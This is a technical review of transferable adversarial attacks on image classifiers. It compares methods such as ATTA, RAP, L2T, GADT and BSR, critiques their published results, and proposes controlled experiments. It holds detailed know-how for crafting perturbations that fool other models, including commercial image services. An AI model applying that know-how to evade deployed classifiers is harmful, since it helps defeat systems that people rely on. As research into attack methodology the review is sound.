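Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, tested the rule on rotation, scaling and translation. They first checked that these transformations weaken adversarial examples. They made 1,000 examples on Inception v3 with each of three attacks (the iterative attack, the momentum attack and random resizing, or DIM) and measured the average loss as they transformed the examples. The loss was highest without any transformation. It fell most for the iterative examples and most slowly for the DIM examples, which the attack had already exposed to resizing.

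The transformations can act as a defence, and the attack uses the one that works best against the current example. The ranges were −18 to 18 degrees for rotation, 0.9 to 1.1 for scale, and −15 to 15 pixels for translation, with the same shift horizontally and vertically. Zhang and colleagues considered these ranges suitable because transformations within them affected adversarial examples strongly and clean images only slightly.

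The test used 1,000 ImageNet images from 1,000 categories, and the surrogates classified all the images correctly. Every attack had a budget of 16, ten iterations and momentum. The random version of the combined attack averages the losses under the three kinds of transformation, with a random value for each. The lowest-loss version instead uses the value of each that gives the lowest loss. It still weights the three kinds equally, so it corrects the imbalance described above only within each kind.

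The table gives success rates for examples crafted on Inception v3. The researchers tested two defended Inception v3 models, and the one in the table is the easier to fool. The defended Inception-ResNet v2 is the hardest to fool of all their targets.

| Attack | Surrogate | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Defended Inception v3 | Defended Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 100% | 51.9% | 51.4% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
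| DIM | 99.5% | 74.5% | 71.3% | 36.3% | 19.7% |
| Random rotation | 98.3% | 79.8% | 76.0% | 37.1% | 20.8% |
| All three, random values | 99.6% | 86.1% | 83.5% | 44.0% | 26.6% |
| All three, lowest loss | 99.2% | 88.0% | 85.9% | 46.9% | 27.5% |

Choosing the transformation with the lowest loss raises the attack's success rate from 86.1% to 88.0% on Inception v4, and from 26.6% to 27.5%, or nine more images, on the hardest defended model. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the attack's average lead over DIM, which is 12.1 percentage points on undefended models. With random values the lead is 10.2 points, so selection adds 1.9. On defended models, selection adds 2.6 of the 11.1 points. Most of the lead therefore comes from combining three kinds of transformation.

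Selecting the transformation with the lowest loss gives a small but consistent gain. The researchers compared random and lowest-loss parameter values for three surrogates, four combinations of transformations and five targets per surrogate. The lowest-loss values did better in 58 of the 60 comparisons, and the average gain across all 60 was 1.8 points. Both exceptions occurred with Inception v4 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target. The success rate fell from 83.4% to 82.2% for translation with rotation, and from 83.6% to 82.5% for scaling with rotation. These differences of 12 and 11 images could be due to chance. Against the defended model that was hardest to attack, the same two attacks improved from 18.8% to 19.9% and from 22.6% to 25.0%.

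The rule lowered success on the surrogate itself in 11 of the 12 settings, by up to 3 points, as would be expected if it reduces overfitting.

It is less clear whether the improvement comes from choosing a value for each image. Since the average loss was highest without any transformation, the lowest-loss angle probably tends to lie towards the ends of the range. Random angles between −18 and 18 degrees average 9 degrees in size, so the selected angles may be larger, and the rule may work partly by making the transformation stronger. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the rule with random draws from a wider range or with fixed values at the ends. They also do not state how many candidates they tried at each step, so the amount of computation the search needs is unknown. An attacker could use the same computation for extra random copies instead.

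The printed algorithm has another problem. In its notation, $x_k^*$ is the transformed image at step $k$, and the update is

$$x_{k+1}^{adv}=x_k^*+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1}).$$

As printed, this line adds the perturbation to the transformed image and keeps the result, so each step rotates and shifts an image that earlier steps have already rotated and shifted. The line also omits clipping, and an 18-degree rotation can change individual pixels by far more than 16, so the final image would generally differ from the original by more than the budget allows. The transformed image in this line may be a misprint for $x_k^{adv}$, since the paper's description of the momentum attack does clip the image and its experiments specify a budget of 16. If the code followed the printed line, the success rates would include errors caused by the transformations themselves, as in Wan and colleagues'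 tests on transposed images. Anyone reproducing the attack should update the untransformed image and check its largest pixel difference from the original.

### Learning the most harmful distortion

A list of angles and scales covers only the distortions that the attacker thought to include. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Adversarial Transformations* (2021), Wu, Su and colleagues instead train a small neural network to produce the distortion that best undoes the attack. They call the method ATTA, for adversarial transformation-enhanced transfer attack. If $H$ is the distortion network, its training loss is

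$$L_H=J(f(H(x^{adv})),y)+\alpha_1 J(f(H(x)),y)+\alpha_2\|x^{adv}-H(x^{adv})\|_2.$$

Minimising the first term makes the surrogate classify the distorted adversarial example correctly again. The second term keeps the distorted clean image correctly classified, and the third limits how much the network changes its input. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are 1 and 10. Training runs for ten rounds. Each round updates an adversarial example ten times, so that the surrogate misclassifies it both with and without the distortion, and then updates the network once.

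The attacker next fixes the network and crafts the final example by raising the sum

$$J(f(x^{adv}),y)+\gamma J(f(H(x^{adv})),y),\qquad \gamma=1,$$

with the ordinary iterative method. The original image therefore always keeps a place in the attack, unlike under a strict lowest-loss rule. The distortion network has only two layers, and its outputs include blurring, sharpening and colour changes.

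Wu and colleagues trained the network and tuned its weights on ImageNet's training images, then tested the attack on 1,000 validation images with a budget of 16 and ten iterations. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, ATTA succeeded on 52.9% of images against Inception v4, compared with 32.3% for the iterative method and 44.4% for momentum. On the defended Inception-ResNet v2, the rates were 18.8%, 17.6% and 16.5%, respectively. With ResNet v2 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target, ATTA reached 64.3%, below the 67.3% for intensity scaling (SIM). This is the one exception to the paper's description of ATTA as consistently better than every baseline on other models.

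The size of the distortion network makes a large difference. In this table, kernel size is the width in pixels of the square patch that each layer combines into one output pixel. The averages are calculated from the published results for the six models other than the surrogate, Inception v3.

| Distortion network | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (iterative method) | 22.7% |
| Two layers, kernels of 4 and 3 | 30.4% |
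| Two layers, kernels of 16 and 3 | 37.1% |
| Two layers, kernels of 32 and 3 | 24.1% |
| Three layers, kernels of 32, 32 and 3 | 23.6% |

The two largest networks lose nearly all of the benefit. Wu and colleagues suggest that these networks overfit to the attack used in training. A more flexible network can find a distortion that removes the perturbations from that attack, and making adversarial examples that withstand this distortion may not help against other models. The attack succeeded on the surrogate 100% of the time with every network.

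ATTA brought smaller gains when Wu and colleagues added it to a stronger attack that already used resizing, translation, intensity scaling and a variant of momentum. Average success on other models rose by 0.7 points with Inception v3 as the surrogate and by 3.4 points with Inception-ResNet v2.

The reported success rates against six further defences are much higher, averaging 78.4% for ATTA, 72.1% for SIM and 71.2% for DIM. But ATTA's examples, which were made on Inception v3, fooled the undefended Inception v4 only 52.9% of the time. Yuan and colleagues, who could not reproduce ATTA from the published details, found this pattern doubtful. DIM shows it too, with 39.2% on Inception v4 and 79.5% on one of the defences, so it may be caused by how the researchers ran the tests.

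ATTA performed much worse in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and momentum as the base attack. Its average success rate over 13 models, including the surrogate, was 40.2%, compared with 38.3% for momentum alone and 49.6% for DIM. DIM's random resizing improved on momentum by about six times as much as ATTA's trained network did. The surrogate differs from those in the original study, and the implementation may differ too, but the benchmark gives little reason to prefer ATTA to DIM.

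### Searching for the worst noise

The weak benchmark result does not rule out the worst-case idea, which has worked better with noise. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, add a second perturbation $n$ to the current example, chosen to undo the attack as far as possible:

$$\max_{x'}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\epsilon_n}J(f(x'+n),y).$$

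The attacker wants an adversarial example whose neighbours also fool the surrogate, because small differences between models are then less likely to restore the right answer. There are too many possible noise patterns to test one by one, so the attacker uses several gradient steps to search for one that weakens the attack. With the usual $\epsilon_n$ of 16/255 and steps of 2/255, each update of the adversarial example requires eight gradients for the search and one for the attack.

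In the same benchmark, this method (RAP) averaged 53.6%, more than 15 points above momentum. MEF, a later attack that also searches for the worst nearby points, averaged 77.5%, the highest of the gradient-based attacks. MEF also uses sampling and reuses earlier gradients, so the worst-case search may not account for its whole lead.

Qin and colleagues found that RAP did slightly worse than ordinary attacks in the early iterations. They suggest that searching for the worst case is wasteful while the example still barely fools the surrogate, and in their main tests they started the search only at iteration 100 of 400. The same concern applies to selecting rotations. During the first few steps, the image is almost clean and the surrogate probably classifies it correctly at every angle. The angle with the lowest loss is then the one at which the object is easiest to classify, which has little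 to do with weaknesses in the perturbation. The printed max-min attack uses the untransformed image for its first step and selects values for the other nine, so it has no comparable delay.

### When a low loss misleads

A low loss may mean that the perturbation depends too much on one angle or scale, which the attacker can correct. It may also mean that the transformation has destroyed the fine detail that the perturbation relies on. In that case, the rule makes the attacker optimize for a problem that may not arise with the target model.

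The lowest-loss rule can select a transformation that replaces each block of ten by ten pixels with its average. The outline of a large object survives the averaging, so the surrogate still recognises the object and the loss is low. However, a perturbation that alternates between +16 and −16 within a block averages to zero and disappears. The gradient is the same for all 100 pixels in a block, so the attacker can only add coarse patterns. These may transfer well to some models, but a target that receives the full-size image might have been easier to fool with fine texture.

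RAP has an extreme version of this problem. When the noise limit equals the perturbation budget, the noise can cancel the perturbation completely and restore the clean image. A perfect search would therefore find a loss no higher than the clean image's for any perturbation. RAP is useful because a few gradient steps find nearby noise that lowers the loss without completely cancelling the perturbation.

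A transformation that destroys the object itself is less of a problem. The surrogate then usually gives the true label a low probability, so the loss is high and the rule does not select that transformation, whereas a rule favouring high loss could. Exceptions can occur when a network tends to give the same label to unrecognisable images. If it labels nearly black images as "spotlight", for example, an extremely dark copy of a spotlight picture could have the lowest loss even though the lamp is no longer visible. The gradient would then mostly describe how to change the label given to nearly black images.

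Comparing the transformed adversarial example with the same transformation of the clean image helps identify these cases. If the surrogate gives the true label 0.95 on the clean copy and 0.90 on the adversarial copy, the transformation has removed nearly all of the attack's effect. The attacker can then make a trial update and measure the loss under every candidate. The selected transformation is probably a poor use of the budget if the loss hardly rises under it or falls sharply under several others. ATTA's second training term measures only whether the distorted clean image remains recognisable, so it can't detect a distortion that blurs the perturbation away.

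Another remedy is to give the worst candidate more weight without ignoring the rest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, note that using only the single worst case makes optimisation unstable and generalises less well. They add a penalty that keeps the weights close to equal. For $K$ candidates with losses $J_i$, the attacker chooses weights $w_i$ that are non-negative and add up to 1, by solving

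$$\min_w\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}w_iJ_i+\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(w_i-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2.$$

The parameter γ controls the strength of the penalty. As γ approaches zero, the lowest-loss candidate receives all the weight, and as γ grows, the weights approach equality. At $\gamma=5$, the three rotations in the first example receive weights of 0.08, 0.40 and 0.52, so the 18-degree copy still has the most influence, but the other two also contribute to the attack.

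On CIFAR-10, the 2019 study reports average improvements of 9% to 35% over a standard attack, depending on whether the attack had to work across several models, images or transformations. The attacker had full access to the models, so these figures do not show how well the examples would transfer. The penalty also cannot correct for a badly chosen set of candidates. In the earlier camera example, where the attack included a 30-degree tilt that never occurred, maximising the lowest loss would again give each tilt 3 units of the budget and fail at all of them.

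## Favouring transformations with higher loss

Some attacks instead favour transformations under which the surrogate's loss is already high. L2T, the attack from *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, changes how often it uses each transformation. GADT adjusts the settings of a blur and a colour change.

### How L2T samples operations

In L2T, an operation is one kind of transformation at one fixed setting, such as a rotation of 36 degrees. The pool has ten kinds with ten settings each, so there are 100 operations. Each operation $o$ has a probability $p_o$ of being drawn. The attacker then repeats four steps for ten iterations:

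1. Draw ten combinations of two operations each, using the current probabilities.
2. Apply each combination to the current adversarial example and average the surrogate's gradients over the ten copies.
3. Add the average to the momentum and update the image.
4. Raise the probabilities of the operations just drawn, by more where the loss was higher.

The idea came from small experiments in which the researchers crafted adversarial examples on ResNet-18 and counted how many of nine other models each example fooled. Choosing one of five operations at each of three iterations gives 125 possible sequences. The best sequence fooled all nine models, while another fooled only five. Ten iterations would give almost 10 million sequences, and the best one differs between images.

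An attacker can't count how many target models an adversarial example fools, so L2T favours transformations that give a higher loss on the surrogate model. The L2T paper doesn't report whether transformation sequences with a higher surrogate loss also fool more target models, although the method depends on this.

Writing $\varphi$ for a combination of operations, the two-level objective is

$$p^*=\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{\varphi\sim p}\big[J(f(\varphi(\tilde x)),y)\big],\qquad \tilde x=\arg\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\varphi\sim p}\big[J(f(\varphi(x')),y)\big].$$

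The second expression defines the best adversarial example for given probabilities, and the first defines the best probabilities for that example. An exact solution would require a complete attack for every candidate set of probabilities. L2T instead alternates between updating the image and updating the probabilities, one step at a time.

Both levels maximise the same average loss. If each copy used a single operation, the exact solution would therefore put all the probability on the operation that allowed the highest loss. Every copy would then be the same, and the attack would lose the variety that is supposed to make its examples transfer. L2T avoids this only because its probabilities stay spread out.

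### One probability update

The probability of a combination, $P(\varphi)$, is the product of the probabilities of its operations. After each image update, L2T changes every $p_o$ as follows:

$$p_o\leftarrow p_o+\rho\sum_{i=1}^{N}J\big(f(\varphi_i(x^{adv})),y\big)\,\frac{\partial P(\varphi_i)}{\partial p_o}.$$

$N$ is the number of copies, and the learning rate ρ is 0.01. The printed algorithm also divides the sum by $N$, but the paper's derivation does not.

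Take three operations with equal probabilities, two copies and one operation per copy. The derivative is then 1 for the operation in the copy and 0 for the others. The attacker happens to draw rotation and block shuffling, with these invented losses:

| Operation | Probability before | Loss | After the update | Divided by the new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.338 | 0.327 |
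| Block shuffling | 0.333 | 3.0 | 0.363 | 0.351 |
| Darkening | 0.333 | not drawn | 0.333 | 0.322 |

Cross-entropy is never negative, so the update never lowers a probability. The new values add up to 1.035, and the last column shows them rescaled to add up to 1. Rotation ends up with a higher probability than darkening, even though its loss was low, because the attacker sampled rotation and not darkening. Darkening might have produced a higher loss.

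This advantage evens out over many updates if the attacker divides by the total each time. On average, the update multiplies $p_o$ by $1+\rho N J_o$, where $J_o$ is the loss under operation $o$, and the division then shrinks every share by the same factor, so an operation's share tends to grow only if its loss is above the average for the pool. But L2T makes only 200 draws from 100 operations, since it runs ten iterations of ten copies with two operations each. If all the operations were equally likely, each would be drawn twice on average, and about 13 would never be drawn.

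The changes are also tiny. When a copy uses two different operations, the derivative for one is the probability of the other, which is 0.01 if all 100 operations in the pool are equally likely. A copy with a loss of 5 would raise the probability of each of its operations from 0.01 to 0.0105, or to 0.01005 if the attacker divides by the ten copies. Sampling would still be almost uniform after ten iterations.

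The L2T paper requires the probabilities to add up to 1, but the printed algorithm has no step that ensures this. Its starting values are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, so about half are negative and cannot be probabilities. The usual fix would be a softmax, which takes the exponential of each value and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. With a softmax, the random starting values would largely decide which operations the attack used, because the updates are far too small to overcome typical starting differences of about 1. The released code may work differently. Recording the probabilities during a run would show whether they change.

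### Results, ablations and cost

The researchers tested L2T on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten iterations. The table gives the average attack success over ten models, including the surrogate. ViT and Visformer are transformers.

| Surrogate | Momentum | Random selection | BSR | L2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 54.3% | 52.4% | 83.0% | 90.0% |
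| Inception v3 | 40.5% | 43.0% | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| ViT | 53.6% | 58.4% | 87.3% | 90.1% |
| Visformer | 57.8% | 65.1% | 85.9% | 96.2% |

L2T had the highest average success rate of the attacks tested on all ten surrogates. Using four surrogates together, it fooled Google's commercial image service on 86.5% of images and Microsoft's on 82.7%. The same examples succeeded 98.5% of the time against a defence that removes noise, but only 47.9% of the time against an adversarially trained model.

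Most of the ablations changed how much variety the attack used. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, using two operations per copy instead of one raised average success on the other nine models from 80.9% to 89.0%, and using five added only another 2.3 points. Increasing the number of copies per step from one to 20 raised average success from 75.7% to 91.1%, and using 50 added another 1.5 points. Running 100 iterations instead of 10 raised average success from 89.5% to 94.8%, while Admix stayed at about 71%.

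*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* also tests the effect of removing each kind of transformation in turn. In its chart, average success falls from 89.7% to 75.5% without block shuffling, to 75.6% without frequency noise and to 76.2% without darkening. Removing translation or the mixing of images lowers it by only 3.1 points. The text gives the drop from removing darkening as 23.5%, but the chart shows 13.5 points. Even the smaller drop is surprising, because a good selection rule should be able to compensate for most of it with the nine kinds of transformation that remain.

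L2T's lead over BSR is smaller in independent tests. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, L2T averages 76.4% and BSR averages 74.0%. The gap is about 1 point on the seven undefended targets and about 5 points on the five defences. OPS, which samples operations and noise without using the loss to select them, averages 91.2%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of selecting by loss, because the attacks also use different operations and numbers of copies. However, OPS also beat L2T in Liang and colleagues' timing test, where the two attacks used similar numbers of copies.

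The amount of computation L2T needs depends heavily on the implementation. With its default of ten copies, it computes half as many gradients per step as BSR. The printed algorithm recomputes the losses after the image update, which adds a forward pass for each copy, or roughly a third more computation. Reusing the losses from the gradient step would avoid this. But the version that Liang and colleagues timed used up to 225 copies, so published results for "L2T" may refer to attacks with very different numbers of copies.

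### Learned and random selection

L2T beat random selection by 31 to 39 points on the nine surrogates where the researchers compared them, and they conclude that random sampling cannot find good sequences. However, their random version seems to have been unusually weak. It did worse than plain momentum with ResNet-18 and averaged only about 2 points more than momentum over the nine surrogates, while BSR, which also makes random draws, reached 83.0% with ResNet-18.

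The paper does not state how many copies or operations the random version used. If it used one copy per step, the comparable L2T result would be 75.7%, and the difference would shrink from 38 points to 23. Even 23 points seems too large a difference to attribute to the learned probabilities, which hardly change in ten iterations with the printed settings. Other differences between the two versions probably account for much of the gap.

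A comparison by Yuan and colleagues better shows how well random selection can work. They trained a network to predict which combinations of transformations would succeed on other models. As a control, they replaced its choices with random ones, using five copies for every method. The table gives averages calculated from their results for the six undefended targets other than the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Momentum | Random selection | Learned selection |
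|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 48.6% | 85.6% | 92.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| ResNet v2-101 | 56.9% | 84.2% | 86.3% |

Random transformations raise the attack success rate by 27 to 37 percentage points, and learned selection adds another 2 to 7. Learned selection helps more against defended models: with Inception v4 as the surrogate, average success on 11 of them was 20.4% for momentum, 50.2% for random selection and 68.8% for learned selection.

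The random version drew from 12 kinds of transformation, while the network chose among 20. The smaller set gave the random version some help, because Yuan and colleagues had removed most of the colour changes, which they had found less effective. Their network also doesn't use the surrogate's loss to choose, so these results don't test whether high loss is a good signal. However, they show that a reasonable random control can come much closer to learned selection than the one in the L2T study did.

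### Tuning blur and saturation in GADT

L2T chooses among fixed settings, but some settings can vary continuously. In *GADT*, the attacker uses gradients to tune the strength of motion blur and colour saturation for each image. This requires transformations that are differentiable with respect to their settings, which the software library Kornia provides.

The first stage tunes the settings θ to minimise

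$$L_{\mathrm{trans}}=-J\big(f(\mathcal{T}(x;\theta)),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(x,\mathcal{T}(x;\theta)\big),\qquad \lambda=1.$$

The first term favours settings under which the surrogate misclassifies the image. MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and transformed pixels, so the second term discourages visible changes. The attacker starts with a blur setting of 0.5 and saturation settings of 0.75, then updates them 20 times using Adam, a standard optimisation method. In the second stage, the attacker starts an ordinary attack from the transformed image, such as ten iterations of a momentum-based attack. Unlike L2T, GADT leaves its transformation in the finished image.

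The tuning happens before the attack adds any perturbation. A high loss in the first stage therefore shows only that blur and altered colours make the surrogate's predictions worse, not how well a perturbation will work on the transformed image.

The fidelity term is also weak if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the budget of 16/255 suggests. A typical pixel change of 0.1, or about 26 on the 0 to 255 scale, adds only 0.01 to the loss, while halving the probability of the true label improves the first term by 0.69. The optimiser can therefore produce a large visible change even when it only modestly increases the surrogate's error.

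An ablation separates the effect of adding the transformations from the effect of tuning them. Examples crafted on VGG16 succeeded against Inception-ResNet v2 48.8% of the time with momentum alone, 66.5% with untuned blur and saturation, and 74.2% with tuned settings. Adding the transformations accounts for 17.7 of the 25.4 points gained, and the split is similar for the other surrogates. The averages below are calculated from the published results for the seven models other than the surrogate. Two of these are versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

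| Surrogate | Momentum | Untuned transformations | Tuned transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 62.3% | 75.3% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 67.3% | 78.4% | 84.6% |
| Inception v3 | 54.0% | 66.7% | 72.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 89.1% |

About two-thirds of the average gain comes from the untuned transformations. Tuning adds between 5 and 6 points, but the study compares it with only one fixed setting. The tuned images may just be more blurred, and if so, a stronger fixed blur might work just as well. The study doesn't report how often the targets misclassify the transformed images without a perturbation, so some of the gain in both columns may come from errors that blur and colour changes cause by themselves.

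To test whether GADT succeeds only because of its 20 extra iterations, the researchers ran the intensity scaling attack (SIM) for 30 iterations instead of 10. They describe the longer runs as a limited improvement, but in their results success fell on the ordinary convolutional targets. For example, the success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-101 to Inception v3 fell from 51.5% to 40.4%, compared with 73.4% for SIM combined with GADT. Extra iterations alone therefore do not explain GADT's lead over SIM. Against the transformer version of CLIP, however, adding GADT lowered SIM's success rate by 8 to 10 percentage points with every surrogate.

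Some of the published figures are probably copying errors. SIM and Admix have the same four success rates against the transformer version of CLIP. For both surrogates tested, the baseline results for momentum, SIM and Admix against an adversarially trained Inception v3 are also identical to those listed elsewhere for Inception-ResNet v2. These duplicates do not affect the ablation above, but they make the reported gains against the adversarially trained model unreliable.

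### How far GADT changes the image

GADT's second stage takes ten steps of 1.6 from the transformed image, so it can add a change of up to 16 to the first stage's change. The printed algorithm never brings the result back to within 16 of the original image. If blur lowers a pixel at the edge of an object from 200 to 150 and the attack lowers it by another 16, the total change is 66. An attack limited to 16 around the clean image cannot make that change, so comparing the two success rates is unfair.

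The study's image-quality measurements do not settle how far the images moved. It reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two images are more alike:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

If every pixel changed by the full 16, the MSE would be 256 and the PSNR about 24 decibels. Any smaller change would give a higher PSNR. But the study reports only 12.6 to 12.8 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 59 per pixel. Even the momentum baseline, which adds no blur, has a PSNR of about 12.6 decibels.

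Either both attacks far exceeded the stated budget or the researchers measured PSNR in an unusual way. They may, for example, have compared images after the normalisation that many classifiers apply, which divides pixel values by roughly 0.22 to 0.23. A typical change of 13 on the 0 to 255 scale would then give a PSNR of about 12.8 decibels if the calculation still assumed a maximum pixel value of 1. This could explain the baseline's result, but it is a guess. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was below 0.1 for every attack, which is extremely low for images meant to differ by faint noise.

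The study also reports image quality less than 0.2 decibels better for GADT than for momentum, and presents this as evidence that the fidelity term works. A difference that small is poor evidence when the measurements are this far from the expected range. A fair test would keep each pixel value in the finished image within 16 of the original, or apply the blur only to temporary copies while computing gradients.

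### Two meanings of a high loss

The loss on a transformed adversarial example can be high because the perturbation still works under that transformation, or because the transformation would confuse the surrogate anyway. The comparison with the clean image suggested for low losses also helps here. In this invented example, the last column subtracts the clean loss from the adversarial loss:

| Transformation | Loss on clean image | Loss on adversarial image | Added by the perturbation |
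|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Block shuffling | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Extreme darkening | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

The lowest-loss rule selects the small rotation, and the highest-loss rule selects extreme darkening. The perturbation has achieved little under either transformation. The surrogate still recognises the rotated object, so the attacker has a clear weakness to correct. It probably already fails to recognise the darkened object, and raising the loss further may not help against a target that receives the image at normal brightness.

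The strongest darkening in L2T's pool divides pixel values by 1,024, so the brightest possible pixel falls from 255 to about 0.25. Backpropagating to the original pixels also divides the gradient by 1,024, so such a copy probably adds almost nothing to the average gradient and mainly wastes computation. The pool also includes a rotation of 360 degrees, which leaves the image unchanged.

An untransformed adversarial example can also have a high loss, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Distortions much stronger than theirs would eventually raise the loss again by making the object unrecognisable, so a rule that picks the transformation with the highest loss could favour either the weakest or the strongest distortions.

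### Whether the two rules conflict

The objectives do conflict when both rules choose from the same candidates. With one operation per copy, L2T's exact objective becomes

$$\max_{x'}\ \max_{\theta\in C}\ J\big(f(\mathcal{T}(x';\theta)),y\big),$$

while the lowest-loss rule approximates the same expression with a minimum over θ. The first is satisfied if the example fools the surrogate under one transformation. The second requires the example to work under all of them.

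A comparison with model training supports the lowest-loss rule. Training lowers a network's loss, so the hardest version of an image is the one with the highest loss, and training on it can help the network generalise. An attack raises the loss, so its hardest case is the transformation with the lowest loss, and giving more weight to high-loss transformations means optimising for cases where the attack already works. In a plain average, the high-loss copies already have larger gradients (see the section on lowest-loss selection), and L2T adds to this imbalance by drawing them more often.

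The highest-loss rule can still be useful if the pool contains many weak transformations. At the start of an attack, when the image is almost clean, a high loss indicates that a transformation is strong enough to change the surrogate's answer. Such a transformation may give more varied gradients than a tiny shift would. This reasoning holds only if the transformation makes the surrogate respond as another model might, rather than making the object unrecognisable. Checking accuracy on transformed clean images could rule out the second case.

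In practice, the low-loss and high-loss rules may also both favour stronger transformations, because researchers have tested them on different candidates. Zhang and colleagues used mild ranges, where the strongest transformations tended to give adversarial examples the lowest loss. GADT tunes blur on clean images, where a stronger setting usually gives a higher loss. Success under both rules would then be evidence that stronger transformations help, but would not show that either low or high loss is a good guide.

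### An experiment covering both rules

Neither the L2T study nor the max-min attack study tested the opposite rule with its own transformations. The 2026 benchmark does not provide a controlled comparison either. L2T scores 36 points higher there than ATTA, which is closer to the lowest-loss rule, but L2T also draws from a large pool and averages several copies, which could explain the whole difference.

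One experiment could test both rules by varying the weights on a fixed set of copies. At each step, the attacker draws $N$ transformations at random, computes the loss $J_i$ and gradient for each, scales every gradient to the same length, and averages them with weights

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\beta J_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\beta J_j}}.$$

When β is 0, all copies have equal weight. A large negative β gives nearly all the weight to the copy with the lowest loss, and a large positive β gives it to the copy with the highest. For the three rotations in the previous section, with losses of 2.30, 0.69 and 0.11, the weights are:

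| β | 0 degrees | 9 degrees | 18 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Every version computes the same number of gradients, so differences in computation cannot affect the result. If a negative β gave the highest success on models not used to choose it, this would support the lowest-loss rule, while a positive β would support the opposite. If the best β were close to 0, attackers could skip selection and focus on choosing a better range.

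The experimenter should repeat the test with a mild pool and a wide one, since the preferred sign may depend on whether the strongest candidates still leave the object recognisable. They should also record the average strength of the transformations under each β and compare the results with those from equally weighted copies drawn at that strength. Without this control, a change in strength could again look like a benefit of selection. Another version of the test could replace $J_i$ with the loss added by the perturbation, which would require one extra forward pass per copy on the clean image.

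The differences may be small, since selecting by lowest loss added only 1.8 percentage points on average in the max-min study. At a success rate of 85%, the standard error from sampling 1,000 images is about 1.1 points, so the experiment would need to use the same images in every condition, several random seeds and more than one surrogate.

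## Tuning parameters on other models

The surrogate's loss is only an indirect guide to whether an adversarial example will fool another model. An attacker who has other models can measure this directly. He crafts one set of examples on the surrogate for each candidate setting, counts how often each set fools the validation models, and keeps the setting with the highest average success:

$$z^*=\arg\max_{z\in G}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{m\in V}\mathrm{ASR}_m(z).$$

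$G$ is the list of candidate settings, $V$ is the set of validation models, and $\mathrm{ASR}_m(z)$ is the success rate against model $m$ of examples crafted with setting $z$. The attacker then fixes the chosen setting $z^*$ and tests it once on models that were not used to choose it. If he changed the setting after seeing those results, the test models would become validation models too.

Liang and Pun validated on eight models and tested on eight others, with convolutional and transformer-style networks in each group. Some models in one group are closely related to models in the other, such as two versions of the same vision transformer that differ only in the size of the patches they divide the image into. The images for both steps apparently came from the same collection, so a setting that happened to suit those images would appear effective in both validation and testing.

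The attacker needs only the validation models' output labels, not their gradients. He can therefore validate on a model that he can query but not inspect, although he could not use it as a surrogate.

### Joint grids and one parameter at a time

Block shuffling with rotation (BSR) has two main parameters, the number of blocks along each side and the largest angle. Liang and Pun considered 1 to 9 blocks and angles from 20 to 160 degrees in steps of 20. They held the angle at the official 24 degrees while they varied the number of blocks, then kept the best number and varied the angle, which takes 9 + 8 = 17 tests. A joint grid, which tries every pair, would take 9 × 8 = 72. With $n$ parameters and $m$ values each, one-at-a-time tuning needs $mn$ tests and a joint grid needs $m^n$.

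The number of settings matters because each one requires a complete set of adversarial examples. At the speed Liang and colleagues measured for BSR on one graphics card, 100 iterations on 1,000 images take about two hours, so 17 settings would take about 34 hours and 72 would take six days. Scoring the examples on eight validation models adds little time because it needs only one forward pass per image on each model.

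One-at-a-time tuning can miss the best pair if the parameters interact. In this invented example, the entries are average success on the validation models:

| | 20 degrees | 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks | 82% | 80% |
| 4 blocks | 79% | 88% |

An attacker who starts at 20 degrees picks 2 blocks, finds that 20 degrees is the better angle for 2 blocks, and stops at 82% success. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because changing either parameter alone lowers success. Starting at 60 degrees would have led to 88%. Running the BSR search from two starting angles would require testing at most 34 combinations, fewer than half of the joint grid.

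### Bisection

Even 17 settings per attack add up when the best values depend on the surrogate and the number of iterations. To tune four attacks for untargeted use, Liang and Pun needed 53 settings for each combination of surrogate and run length, and they had ten such combinations. They therefore propose a faster search that relies on the rise and fall of success with strength described earlier. For each parameter, the attacker

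1. crafts examples at the low end and the high end of the range,
2. scores both sets on the validation models,
3. moves the worse end to the midpoint, and
4. repeats this $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ times.

One end keeps its score from the previous round, so each round after the first needs only one new set of examples. For Admix, the search tests six of the 21 candidate weights over five rounds. For BSR, it tests nine settings in total instead of 17.

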